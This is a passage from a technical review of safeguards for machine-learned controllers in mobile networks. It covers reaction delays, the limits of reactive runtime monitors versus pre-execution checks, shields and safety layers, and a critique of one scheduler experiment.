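A command can also arrive long before its effect is measurable. In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026), a base station built from open-source software acknowledged a new capacity limit for a slice within 2.5 to 6.9 milliseconds, but the measurements first changed 1.25 to 1.88 seconds after the command. Part of that delay came from filling the measurement window and part from senders adjusting their speed, so the limit may have taken effect much sooner. Still, a safeguard that relies on these measurements cannot confirm for more than a second whether its intervention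 worked. If the intervention failed, the controller in the example cell will have executed over a hundred more schedules by then.

The rApp loop described earlier is even slower, at about 7 seconds. These figures cover different parts of the reaction time, so they don't show which system would make the best safeguard.

A field study in Denmark gives a better idea of the harm a delay causes. For *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) drove a vehicle around a rural route while it sent data over two commercial 5G networks at once. They then replayed the recordings to compare several ways of protecting the connection, all simple rules that involved no learning.

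The reaction times come from a model, not from measurements. A rule that switches networks can't respond until a measurement shows the problem, and its next decision can then be up to 100 milliseconds away. The modem measures signal strength only once a second, so a switch based on signal strength can take up to 1.1 seconds. Packet delays usually show a problem sooner. The table gives the results for data sent at 4 megabits per second, with the better of the two networks as the main network.

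| Method | Extra data sent | 95% of packets arrive within | 99% of packets arrive within | Packets slower than 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network only | none | 283 ms | 1,952 ms | 2.8% |
| Switch when the signal is weak | none | 281 ms | 2,497 ms | 3.1% |
| Switch when packets are late | none | 152 ms | 1,099 ms | 1.4% |
| Send copies on both networks when packets are late | 8.4% | 81 ms | 207 ms | 0.01% |
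| Always send copies on both networks | 100% | 53 ms | 185 ms | 0.004% |

Switching networks when packets were late halved the share of very slow packets. Switching based on signal strength made matters slightly worse, because it sometimes moved traffic to a network in worse condition. Copying packets to both networks worked far better than either kind of switching, although it also started only after a problem appeared. Copying has no 100-millisecond decision cycle, and a packet still gets through if either network delivers it. So the choice of intervention can matter more than its speed, at least on this route. Constant copying gave the best results because it doesn't have to react, but it doubles the data sent.

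### How long a service can wait

A 3GPP specification published by ETSI (2025) gives a general URLLC target that 99.999% of small packets should cross the radio link within 1 millisecond. A safeguard that reacts in 150 milliseconds is far too slow to keep a packet within that limit, and so is any xApp, because xApp control loops take at least about 10 milliseconds.

However, many applications can cope with a missing packet if the next one arrives soon enough. ETSI (2026) defines survival time as the time an application can continue without an expected message. The service counts as unavailable if the message has still not arrived after the maximum permitted delay plus the survival time.

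ETSI's *Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024) lists values for many uses. For five of them, the table shows the sum of the two limits alongside the reaction times in the example cell. The comparison assumes that the fault blocks every message.

| Application | Time between messages | Survival time | Unavailable after about | Fault of 150 ms | Fault of 2.85 s |
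|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control in a machine, fastest class | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | fails | fails |
| Emergency stop on a mobile operating panel | 8 ms | 16 ms | 24 ms | fails | fails |
| Coordination between machine controllers, slower class | 50 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | fails | fails |
| Mobile robots, slowest class | 500 ms | 500 ms | 1 s | survives | fails |
| Process sensors, slowest class | 60 s | 180 s | 3 min | survives | survives |

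ETSI gives a survival time of zero for closed-loop control in process automation, such as keeping a chemical process at the right pressure. The first late message makes the service unavailable, so any schedule that delays a message past its limit is an unsafe action that no reactive safeguard can prevent.

Accounting for survival time can make a service's calculated reliability very high. If a network loses one message in 1,000 and the application can tolerate one missing message, the service fails only when two in a row are lost. If losses are independent, the chance of this is 0.001², or one in a million. ETSI includes this calculation but warns that independence is often an unrealistic assumption. This is especially true for a faulty learned controller, which may repeat the same mistake until something stops it. If the controller leaves a device out for 150 milliseconds, the losses are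 consecutive, and tolerating one missing message does not prevent the service from failing.

### Averages that hide short violations

A network can meet an average delay target while briefly failing badly. Besides the reliability target, ETSI sets an average delay target of 0.5 milliseconds in each direction for URLLC. If 999 packets take 0.4 milliseconds each and one takes 100, the average is (999 × 0.4 + 100)/1,000 = 0.4996 milliseconds. This meets the target, though the slow packet arrived 99 milliseconds after its 1-millisecond deadline.

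Reliability percentages are averages too. If a device sends a packet every millisecond, a 150-millisecond fault blocks 150 packets. At 99.999% reliability, the network may lose one packet in 100,000, so losing 150 uses up the allowance for 15 million packets, or about 4.2 hours of sending. The controller could therefore cause this outage five times a day and still meet the target if the network lost almost nothing else, even though each outage could stop a machine that depends on those packets. A 2.85-second fault would use up more than three days' allowance.

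A short failure is also likely to go unnoticed when the measurement period is long. A total failure lasting 150 milliseconds lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points in a one-second report, but by less than 0.02 points in a 15-minute one. To find such failures, an operator could record the longest gap between messages for each device, because normal operation during the rest of the day doesn't reduce it.

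### Harm that outlasts the fault

Some harm stops when the action that caused it stops. If the controller gives a video call too little capacity for 150 milliseconds, the picture may freeze briefly and then recover. In such cases, halving the reaction time roughly halves the harm, so a faster reactive safeguard is worth having even if it never prevents the freeze.

Harm can also persist after the network is working again. According to ETSI, an application whose survival time has run out may begin an emergency shutdown and enter a predefined safe state. When messages start to arrive again, the network counts as available, but the application may stay down until it completes its own recovery. A faster reaction may therefore help little unless it restores messages before the survival time runs out. For the emergency-stop panel, which tolerates about 24 milliseconds, cutting the reaction time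 from 150 milliseconds to 60 may achieve nothing, while cutting it to 20 could avoid the shutdown.

A backlog is another kind of persistent harm. Suppose a cell can deliver 100 messages every 10 milliseconds and receives 90. If a fault stops all deliveries for 150 milliseconds, 1,350 messages pile up. After the fault, the cell can clear only 10 of them every 10 milliseconds because new messages keep arriving, so it needs another 1.35 seconds to catch up. After a fault of 2.85 seconds, it needs over 25 seconds. In a cell running at half capacity, the backlog would clear about as quickly as it built up.

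Harm spreads when devices or other cells respond to the fault. ETSI describes how, in industrial automation, the sender of an alarm waits a preset time for an acknowledgement and may then send the alarm again. If a thousand devices lose their alarms during the same 150 milliseconds and all resend them after the same wait, the repeats will also fall within a 150-millisecond window. This retry storm can overload the cell again just after the fallback has taken over.

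Some devices also send far more messages in an emergency. Terminals that monitor power lines normally exchange a short message every second to confirm that they are working, but ETSI specifies one every 2 milliseconds during a fault in the power grid. With 54 terminals per square kilometre, that raises the load from 54 messages a second to 27,000. A schedule that worked an hour earlier could then leave far too little capacity for these terminals.

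Overload can spread from one cell to its neighbours. If two cells of equal capacity are each at 90% load and a fifth of the first cell's load moves to the second, the second is at 108%. Its controller may then push users out to other cells. Replacing the learned controller in the first cell doesn't relieve the second until the users it took on move back.

Lost control messages make the harm harder to stop. A phone that misses the command to change cells may lose its connection and have to set it up again, which takes more control messages. The fault can also slow the safeguard. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues point out that a controller that measures packet delays has to wait for packets to arrive, so it reacts more slowly when the delays are very long. A safeguard may therefore take longer to react in an emergency than measurements in a healthy network suggest.

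### When a delayed fallback is still in time

The Simplex guarantee for fallback controllers assumed that a switch takes effect before the next action. With a delay, the learned controller may take several more steps after the monitor last saw the network inside the trigger set. If it can take at most *d* steps, the condition becomes:

every state that the network can reach from the trigger set within *d* steps must be recoverable.

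For example, suppose the load *x* in a cell follows

next *x* = 1.08*x* + *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the load that the learned controller adds, at most 0.05 per step, and *w* is an unpredictable change in demand, at most 0.01. The limit is 1. The fallback is strong enough to hold any load up to the limit, so every load up to 1 is recoverable. (At the limit itself, this means removing at least 0.09 per step.)

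In the worst case, the controller and the users together add 0.06 at every step. From a starting load *x*₀, the load after *d* steps is then

1.08ᵈ(*x*₀ + 0.75) − 0.75.

This must not exceed 1, so the highest load at which the monitor can safely leave the learned controller in charge is

1.75/1.08ᵈ − 0.75.

| Steps before the fallback takes effect | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
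| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | none |

If the fallback takes three steps to act, a load of 0.63 rises in the worst case to 0.74, 0.86 and then 0.99, just within the limit. A load of 0.7 could exceed the limit, reaching 1.08 by the third step. With a twelve-step delay, even an empty cell could reach 1.14 before the fallback acts, so no trigger threshold is low enough to guarantee that the load stays within the limit.

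If each step lasts 50 milliseconds, a reaction time of 150 milliseconds is three steps, and the monitor can use a trigger of about 0.64. If the load changes every 10 milliseconds instead, the same reaction time is fifteen steps, and the safeguard cannot guarantee that unsafe actions are avoided. With a delay of ten steps, a safe trigger still exists, but the learned controller would run only when the cell was almost empty, so an operator would gain little from it.

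Engineers can also express the condition as a time budget. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) does this for controllers that need regular replacement, using a car's cruise control as the example. Suppose a new control law takes 20 milliseconds to compute and verify, but the proof that the current one is safe holds for only another 19. A scheduler that checks only whether the car is safe now may start too late. Malik's scheduler compares the remaining time with the worst-case delay for generating, communicating, verifying and handing over the replacement, plus two measurement intervals. If the car takes measurements every 5 milliseconds, the scheduler starts when 30 milliseconds remain. Engineers derive the formula for the remaining time in advance, so the scheduler doesn't have to simulate the car while it is moving.

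If the replacement isn't ready in time, a fallback takes over, and Malik assumes that this switch is instantaneous. In a network, the time budget would have to include the switching time and an upper bound on every delay, whereas experiments mostly report medians and ranges. In the fast O-RAN loop, every report arrived within 20 milliseconds, but the longest delay in a test isn't necessarily the longest possible one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) lists safety assurance that accounts for such delays as an open problem in AI-controlled networks. Finding a reliable bound is particularly difficult when the safeguard's messages cross the same network that the learned controller may be overloading.

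## Why intervention after execution cannot guarantee avoidance

A faster safeguard would not fully answer Ibrahim and Nordin's criticism. Even if engineers could prove that a safeguard always reacts within a microsecond, when the controller in the example cell scheduled two clashing devices, the schedule would break the limit on the signal ratio before the safeguard reacted. Ibrahim and Nordin list the late reaction and the missing guarantee as separate limitations, but with a few more premises the missing guarantee follows from the late reaction.

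### The argument, premise by premise

A guarantee has to cover every run that could happen, where a run is the sequence of actions that execute. One possible run with an unsafe action in it is enough to refute the guarantee, however unlikely that run is. The argument that such a run exists goes like this:

1. "No unsafe action ever executes" is a safety property.
2. Once a run has violated a safety property, nothing that happens later can repair it.
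3. A reactive safeguard cannot stop an action that the learned controller takes while it is in charge. It can only respond afterwards.
4. At some point the learned controller is in charge and could take an unsafe action.

So there is a possible run in which an unsafe action executes, and the safeguard does not guarantee avoidance.

The premises about safety properties are true by definition, and so is the premise that a reactive safeguard cannot stop an action. Only the last premise, which Ibrahim and Nordin leave unstated, is a factual claim about a particular network. It would be false if the controller were incapable of unsafe actions. It would also be false if the safeguard switched to the fallback whenever an unsafe action was available. But in a cell with thirty devices, two that clash will nearly always have data waiting, so the learned controller would hardly ever run.

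### What makes a requirement a safety property

A requirement can be treated as the set *P* of all runs that meet it. *P* is a safety property if

for every run *σ* outside *P*, there is a number *i* such that *σ*[..*i*] followed by *τ* is outside *P* for every continuation *τ*,

where *σ*[..*i*] means the first *i* actions of *σ*. In other words, every violation happens at a definite point, and no future can put the run right after that. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, takes this definition from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport.

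If the third schedule of a run contains a clash, the run will still contain that clash no matter how many perfect schedules follow. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) make the same point about computer files in *Edit Automata*. A program that has opened a forbidden file cannot "un-access" it.

By contrast, "in the long run, at most one packet in 100,000 is late" is not a safety property, because after any bad start, enough punctual packets bring the share back down. If the target applies to each day separately, it becomes a safety property, because later days cannot make up for a day with too many late packets. But many packets have to be late before a day exceeds its limit, which gives a safeguard time to act. The daily limits in OnSlicing, the system that divides capacity among network slices, left time to act in this way.

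### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers have worked out in general which requirements a monitor can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues say that a monitor must satisfy soundness (every externally observable run meets the requirement) and transparency (runs that already met it keep their meaning). Without transparency, enforcement would be easy and mostly useless, since a monitor could prevent every clash by switching off the cell.

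Schneider studied monitors that check each step before a program executes it and terminate the program if the step would break the rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about future steps and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Even these monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program works because it also stops the count. In the example cell, withholding schedules would only make the alarm sensor wait longer.

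Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this difference into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two of their rules show why this matters:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse logins, so it can enforce the rule.
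- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After three units without a delivery, the run still obeys the rule, because the delivery could come immediately. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot stop the tick.

Both rules are safety properties, but a login completes a violation of one and a tick completes a violation of the other. Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: every violation is completed by an action the monitor can prevent, a computer can decide whether a run so far could still obey the rule, and the rule is satisfied before anything has happened.

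A reactive safeguard can observe a schedule, like a clock tick, but cannot prevent it. A schedule that makes two devices clash completes the violation, so the rule against clashes fails the test. If each schedule had to pass through the monitor before it took effect, the same rule would meet all the conditions.

Engineers can run this test before deployment. For a rule written as a finite automaton, like the one for the delay rule in runtime verification, software can look for a state in which an event that the monitor cannot prevent would immediately violate the rule. Basin and colleagues show that this computation can become very demanding for large automata, and that no algorithm can do it for every rule that needs an unlimited memory of past events. But many operating rules are small, and an operator could find out in advance which of those need a pre-execution check.

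*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) refines the division, because a monitor may be able to add an action but not stop it, or the reverse.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor stop it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | an extra delay before a request |
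| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

Their Corollary 2 covers the extreme case in which every action is only observable. If the monitor must also leave valid runs unchanged, the only rule it can enforce is one that every conceivable run satisfies. A run with no actions is acceptable, and the monitor cannot reject the first action or any action after it. It therefore accepts every run, so if any run broke the rule, the monitor would let the violation through.

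This result assumes that the program might do anything at all. Basin and colleagues instead allow for a set *U* of runs that can actually occur, which they call the trace universe. With that restriction, the same reasoning shows that a monitor that can only observe enforces *P* if and only if

*U* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that every run that can occur already obeys the rule. The controller then never breaks the rule, with or without the monitor.

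### Harm that takes several steps

Corollary 2 describes an alarm that nobody acts on. A reactive safeguard, by contrast, can issue its own commands after the controller has acted. Khoury and Hallé also analyse such a monitor, which must accept every action immediately but can add others afterwards.

One example is the rule that an action *a* must never happen twice in a row. This is a safety property, and a monitor that waits for the second *a* is too late to enforce it. But the monitor can prevent the violation without stopping any action by inserting a different action after every *a*.

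This approach requires a looser notion of transparency. The monitor must add something after every *a*, even when the program was about to do something else anyway, so it changes runs that were already fine. Khoury and Hallé accept such changes as long as all of the program's own actions remain, but concede that this loose standard may not be realistic.

In general, they prove that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule exactly when there is a stricter rule that it can always satisfy again by adding a finite number of actions. In the example, the stricter rule is "something else immediately follows every *a*". No such stricter rule exists for "no schedule ever contains a clash", because the controller might schedule a clash at any moment and no added action could remove it from the record. The argument against reactive safeguards therefore holds even for those that can issue commands.

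In the cell, *a* could be a schedule that leaves out the alarm sensor. Suppose the cell may leave it out once but never twice in a row, and the safeguard can add a transmission for the sensor between two schedules. If the safeguard does this after every omission, the rule holds whatever the controller does.

A slower safeguard can enforce only a more tolerant rule. If up to 15 more schedules can execute before the extra transmission takes effect, the safeguard could enforce "never left out 20 times in a row" by responding to the fourth omission. It could not enforce "never left out 10 times in a row", because the tenth omission might occur before its first response took effect.

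The table compares three rules for the cell. The monitor that adds commands does so only after the controller's action has executed.

| Rule | Monitor that only reports | Monitor that adds commands | Monitor that blocks commands beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule contains a clash | no | no | yes |
| The alarm sensor never waits longer than 200 ms | no | yes, if it reacts in time | no, because blocking a schedule does not serve the sensor |
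| A slice eventually releases any spectrum it reserves | no | yes, by releasing the spectrum itself | no, because it would also have to block slices that were going to release it |

So acting beforehand is not always better. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a result like the one in the last row for AI agents that send emails and move money. A check that must immediately allow or block each payment cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come.

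*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example of preventing harm between steps. A car with a faulty cruise control starts 95 metres behind another car and must stay more than 10 metres away. The faulty controller issues at most one command a second, and if the car follows them all, it eventually gets too close. Sarwar and colleagues add a program that calculates how the distance will change between the controller's commands and inserts its own. It commands the car to hold its speed after 5.22 seconds and to slow down after 10.67 seconds. The distance never falls to 10 metres. The program also delays one of the controller's commands to accelerate and suppresses another, so it is partly a pre-execution check.

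### Guarantees about states and guarantees about actions

The Simplex architecture looks like a counterexample to this argument, because its fallback can take over after the learned controller has acted and still guarantee that the network never leaves the safe set.

But that guarantee holds only if every action the learned controller can take in the trigger set leads to a recoverable state. Since recoverable states are safe, none of those actions can break a limit immediately. Simplex therefore assumes that the learned controller cannot take an unsafe action while it is in charge, which contradicts the argument's last premise.

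In the overload example, engineers knew that the worst command adds at most 0.1 to the load. If one command could add 0.8, a load of 0.3 could jump to 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.25 in a single step, causing an overload before any fallback could act.

A guarantee about states means that the network never enters a state that breaks a limit, while a guarantee about actions means that no command breaks a limit as soon as it executes. Engineers can turn a limit on actions into a limit on states by counting the latest schedule as part of the state, but this does not help the safeguard. A clashing schedule would then take the network from a safe state to an unsafe one in a single step, and the trigger set would shrink to the states in which no clash is possible.

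Whether a reactive safeguard can guarantee safety depends on how far a single command can move the network. Load, queues and the distance between cars change gradually, at least when each command's effect is limited, so a safeguard can give guarantees about them, but not about radio collisions or dropped emergency calls.

### Fewer unsafe actions

A safeguard that cannot prevent the first unsafe action may still prevent thousands of others. If a fault makes the controller schedule a clash every time, the cell executes 360,000 bad schedules in an hour without a safeguard. A runtime verifier that triggers the fallback within 150 milliseconds reduces that to about 15.

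A reactive safeguard can even guarantee a limit on the number of unsafe schedules that execute. If the verifier catches every clash, its reaction time has a proven upper bound, the fallback never causes a clash and the learned controller never gets control back, at most 15 unsafe schedules will ever execute. This limit is also a safety property, and a reactive safeguard can enforce it because there is time to act between the first clash and the sixteenth. In *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues (2014) similarly classify requirements by the number of observed steps for which a system may deviate from them.

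If an operator returns control to the learned controller after each fault, up to 15 more clashes can follow each return, so the total is no longer limited. If the controller makes isolated mistakes, say one clash a day, a quick takeover prevents almost no clashes unless it is permanent. A limit on the number of bad schedules may be enough for a video service, but not when the first bad schedule could drop an emergency call.

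### Unlikely unsafe actions

Absolute guarantees are rare in engineering, so an operator might reasonably settle for a very small probability of an unsafe action. But a reactive safeguard does not change the probability of an unsafe action that comes without warning. Any bound on that probability has to come from evidence about the controller.

The evidence is hard to collect because the controller acts so often. The example cell executes 8.64 million schedules a day. If the schedules are independent, keeping the chance of any clash in a day below 1% requires the probability of a clash per schedule to be below about one in 860 million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 2.6 billion consecutive schedules without a clash. That is ten months of operation for one cell, or about a day for 300 identical cells. The result applies only as long as conditions stay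 as they were during the test.

Ray also distinguishes strict enforcement, which holds for every possible sequence of actions, from a statistical bound on risk. The bound assumes that violations in operation resemble those in the data used to set the threshold, and sometimes it can be met only by blocking everything. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) applies such bounds to a mobile network. Every action must meet a risk limit for its class before the system commits to it, so this is a probabilistic pre-execution check.

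A probabilistic bound can therefore be a sensible replacement for a guarantee of avoidance, but it does not show that the guarantee was available.

### Controllers verified in advance

Schneider points out that a program needs no monitor if someone has proved that it never breaks the rule. In this case, *U* ⊆ *P*, and the proof about the controller, rather than the reactive safeguard, guarantees avoidance. The safeguard is still useful in case the proof or its assumptions are wrong.

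Partial proofs can help a monitor enforce rules that it could not enforce alone. Ligatti and colleagues describe a rule that a program must close all its files before it exits. A monitor that can only halt programs cannot normally enforce this rule, because when a program opens a file, the monitor cannot determine whether the program will close it. But if another tool has already inserted a closing command at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program continue.

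The same approach could work for learned controllers. It could be easy to prove that none of a neural network's commands adds more than 0.1 to the load, especially if the radio equipment rejects larger changes, even if proving that the network always makes good decisions may be hopeless. With that limit, an overload takes several commands, so a reactive safeguard has time to prevent it. However, the limit on each command is enforced before execution.

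### When a command counts as executed

Some commands take effect only after a delay. Suppose the base station stores a new antenna setting for 50 milliseconds before applying it, and a monitor cancels the setting during that time. The monitor acts after the controller has sent the command, but still prevents any harm.

This is consistent with the argument. The antenna had not moved, so the command had not executed and the monitor was a pre-execution check. The example shows that engineers have to decide when a command counts as executed before they can say whether a safeguard is reactive. They may be able to delay that point by adding a waiting period.

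Software can often undo much of what it does. Charafeddine and colleagues describe monitors that cancel a bad step immediately and return the program to its previous state, so it can try something else. If nobody outside the program has noticed the step, this is as good as preventing it.

A step cannot be cancelled once it has had an effect outside the system. Khoury and Hallé quote an example from later work by Ligatti and colleagues, in which a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then cancel the email, because getting the reply requires actually sending it. A radio transmission is similar, because the base station detects whether two devices clash by letting them transmit.

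Waiting also has a drawback. Ligatti and colleagues note that in interactive programs, delaying an action usually changes what it means, so the monitor is no longer transparent. An antenna setting can be held for 50 milliseconds without harm, but a schedule held that long would miss five scheduling turns and rely on outdated measurements.

### The limit of observation

The monitor often can't recognise an unsafe action, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can. Suppose a controller proposes to switch off a cell for the night. The cell has no traffic, and measurements indicate that its neighbours cover the whole area. That is usually correct, but there might be a basement that only this cell reaches, and someone in it might be about to need an ambulance. Until that person tries to call, the measurements are the same as they would be if the neighbours did cover the whole area.

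A monitor's decision depends only on its measurements and settings. If its measurements *m*(*x*) and *m*(*y*) are the same in situations *x* and *y*, it has to treat both situations the same way. It can allow the switch-off in both, which sometimes cuts off the person in the basement, or block it in both, which wastes energy every night. Deciding at random doesn't solve this problem, because a monitor that blocks one switch-off in ten prevents only a tenth of the harm and also loses a tenth of the savings from harmless switch-offs.

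Ray proves a more general version for measurements that carry some information but not enough. For any share of unsafe actions that an operator is willing to miss, there is a minimum share of safe actions that the monitor must block. No rule or combination of rules can get below this minimum with the same information, but better measurements, such as a survey of indoor coverage, can lower it.

This limit applies to pre-execution checks as well as reactive safeguards. A reactive safeguard has more information because it also uses data from after the action. If the phone in the basement loses its connection when the cell is switched off, the two situations can then be told apart. But this information is not available until the harm occurs.

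Researchers can partly avoid the problem in simulations. In the wireless system with risk limits, they judge each action by the true state of the simulated network, for example whether the load on a cell stays within its capacity. The program that decides whether to carry out the action has no access to that state. In a live network, nobody knows the true state, so passing every check shows only that an action is safe according to the available measurements.

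A monitor also cannot determine what a controller could do, because it observes only what a program does while it runs, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) explains. A controller that can never schedule a clash and one that would do so for a single rare combination of queue lengths look the same to the monitor until that combination occurs.

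## Checking actions before execution: gains, costs and assumptions

A pre-execution check can stop an unsafe action from executing, which no reactive safeguard can do. But the check has to predict what an action will do to recognise that it is unsafe, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction. Ibrahim and Nordin propose such a check for wireless scheduling, and other researchers have built checks for network slices and for agents based on language models.

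### Training against violations

Engineers can also try to train a controller to respect limits. In the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, each violation has a cost, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost does not exceed a threshold. If the threshold is an average of one clash per run, a policy that causes no clashes in 99 runs and 100 clashes in the next one satisfies it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as only statistical.

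*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes three requirements that people easily confuse:

- the expected total cost stays below a threshold;
- with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every state in a run is safe;
- every action at every step satisfies the limit.

Only the last of these rules out unsafe actions altogether. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out another drawback of training penalties, which is that the controller has to break the limits often enough for the penalties to change its behaviour. Penalties are still useful alongside a check, because a controller that rarely proposes unsafe actions rarely needs correcting.

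### Shields

A shield lets the learned controller choose freely among safe actions and blocks the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two versions. One gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the other replaces its choice if that choice is unsafe. (They call the shield a "reactive system", but in computer science this means any program that keeps responding to inputs. Their shield acts before execution.)

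A shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose two alarm sensors in the example cell clash if scheduled together, and each must transmit at least once in every five schedules. If both have missed four in a row, no safe schedule remains, because leaving either one out breaks its time limit and scheduling both causes a clash. A check that looks only at the next schedule would let this happen, because the fourth omission breaks no limit. A shield would have made one sensor transmit in the fourth schedule.

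Engineers compute the shield in advance by treating control as a game against the environment. They start with all the states that obey the rule, and delete any state in which the environment can leave the controller with no action that leads to a remaining state. They repeat this until no more states qualify for deletion. In the example, they delete only the state in which both sensors have missed four turns, because in every other state the controller always has an action that leads to a remaining state. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to the remaining states. These states resemble the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture, but they don't depend on a particular fallback controller.

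To build a shield, engineers need a written safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real network might do. If it does, the guarantee holds for any learned controller, even during training. The guarantee no longer holds if a third sensor joins the cell and clashes with the other two, because the old shield's model doesn't include it.

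### Projection to the nearest safe action

A list of safe actions is impractical when the controller sets continuous quantities, such as how much traffic to admit, because there are infinitely many possibilities. Dalal and colleagues instead change the proposed action as little as possible. Their safety layer predicts one measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, one step ahead:

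next value = current value + *g*·*a*,

where *a* is the list of numbers in the action and *g* is how strongly each of them affects the quantity. A neural network estimates *g* from the current state. If the predicted value exceeds the limit *C*, the layer replaces *a* with

*a*\* = *a* − *λg*, where *λ* = (current value + *g*·*a* − *C*)/(*g*·*g*).

Suppose a cell is at 70% load with a limit of 90%, and each unit of web traffic adds 10 percentage points and each unit of video adds 20. The controller proposes to admit 2 units of web traffic and 1 of video, which would bring the load to 110%. Then *λ* = 20/(10² + 20²) = 0.04, and the corrected action admits 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 units of web traffic and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units of video, for a predicted load of exactly 90%.

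The formula assumes that a safe action exists and that at most one limit matters at a time. If the operator has also promised to admit at least 0.5 units of video, the corrected action breaks that promise, although 1 unit of web traffic and 0.5 of video would have met both limits. The method also assumes that the prediction is right. Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in simulated tasks where an object had to keep its distance from boundaries. But they had first trained the prediction model on 1,000 runs of random actions per task, ending each run early if the object broke a limit. Using the method in a live network would require collecting such data safely.

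### Ibrahim and Nordin's scheduler

Ibrahim and Nordin use a certificate, which is evidence of safety that a simple program can verify quickly. They simulate a cell with 30 devices and 4 channels for 1,000 time slots per run. In each slot, a learned scheduler proposes up to four devices. A conflict graph records which pairs of devices, about 34% of them, would break the limit on the signal ratio if they transmitted together.

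If no two devices in a proposal conflict, the checker lets it go ahead. Otherwise, it goes through the devices one by one and keeps each one that does not conflict with those already kept. For example, if A conflicts with B, and B with C, it reduces the proposal A, B, C, D to A, C, D. Confirming that four scheduled devices do not conflict takes only six lookups.

They combine this with an "empowerment budget", meant to balance safety against the scheduler's freedom. The budget starts at 8, and correcting a schedule that includes several devices reduces it by 4. While the budget is below 6, the system allows only one device per slot, so a single correction can trigger the restriction.

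| System | Packets served per run | Slots with a corrected proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler alone | about 4,000 | none |
| "Reactive" guard | about 2,300 to 2,700 | about 900 to 1,000 |
| Certificate and budget | about 1,000 | about 900 to 1,000 |

This experiment did not test intervention after the fact, because both guards correct actions after they are proposed and before they are executed. Ibrahim and Nordin describe the reactive guard as correcting after the proposal and their own as correcting before execution, but they also state that both execute only certified actions. A real test of a reactive safeguard would let the first clash happen and count how many more followed before the safeguard took over.

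The budget rule, not the certificate, caused the drop from over 2,300 packets to 1,000. In 950 to 1,000 slots per run, the checker certified a schedule and the rule then cut it to one device. Ibrahim and Nordin deliberately chose a tight budget and note that a looser one would restore throughput without weakening the certificate.

The figure of 4,000 is a poor benchmark because it includes packets sent in unsafe schedules. If conflicts were spread evenly over the pairs, a device would avoid conflict with the three others in its schedule about 29% of the time (0.66³). About 1,150 of the 4,000 packets would then be free of conflict, although the stronger device's packet in a conflicting pair might still get through.

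Under the same assumption, a random choice of four devices would need correction in about 92% of slots, roughly the rate both guards recorded. This suggests that the scheduler learned little about avoiding conflicts. A possible reason is that it learned from the corrected schedules instead of its own proposals, much like the pendulum controllers that came to depend on their fallback.

The cell was also overloaded in every test. At the lightest load, each device received a packet with probability 0.2 per slot, so about 6 packets arrived per slot in a cell that could serve at most 4. With one device transmitting per slot, about five in six packets stay in the queue. If the slots lasted 10 milliseconds and the devices took turns, each would transmit every 300 milliseconds, too rarely for an alarm sensor with a 50-millisecond limit. The schedules would satisfy the interference limit but break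 a time limit that the checker does not cover.

### Safe in pairs, unsafe in threes

Ibrahim and Nordin's claim that a schedule is safe if and only if it contains no conflicting pair does not follow from their own interference formula. Suppose three devices all arrive with strength 1, the noise is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. Any two of them can transmit together, because each has a ratio of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. If all three transmit, each has a ratio of 1/(2 + 0.1), or 0.48, and every transmission fails, yet the checker certifies the schedule because no pair conflicts.

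At any threshold below 1, a weak device that only just gets through alongside one strong device can fail alongside two. The threshold in the experiment must have been below 1 if the graph came from the formula. At 1 or more, every pair would conflict, since two signals cannot each be stronger than the other, but only 34% of pairs did.

The formula may also be too strict, because it adds up the interference from every scheduled device, even though devices on separate channels should barely interfere with one another. Ibrahim and Nordin do not explain how the scheduler assigns devices to channels, so it is unclear which error matters more.

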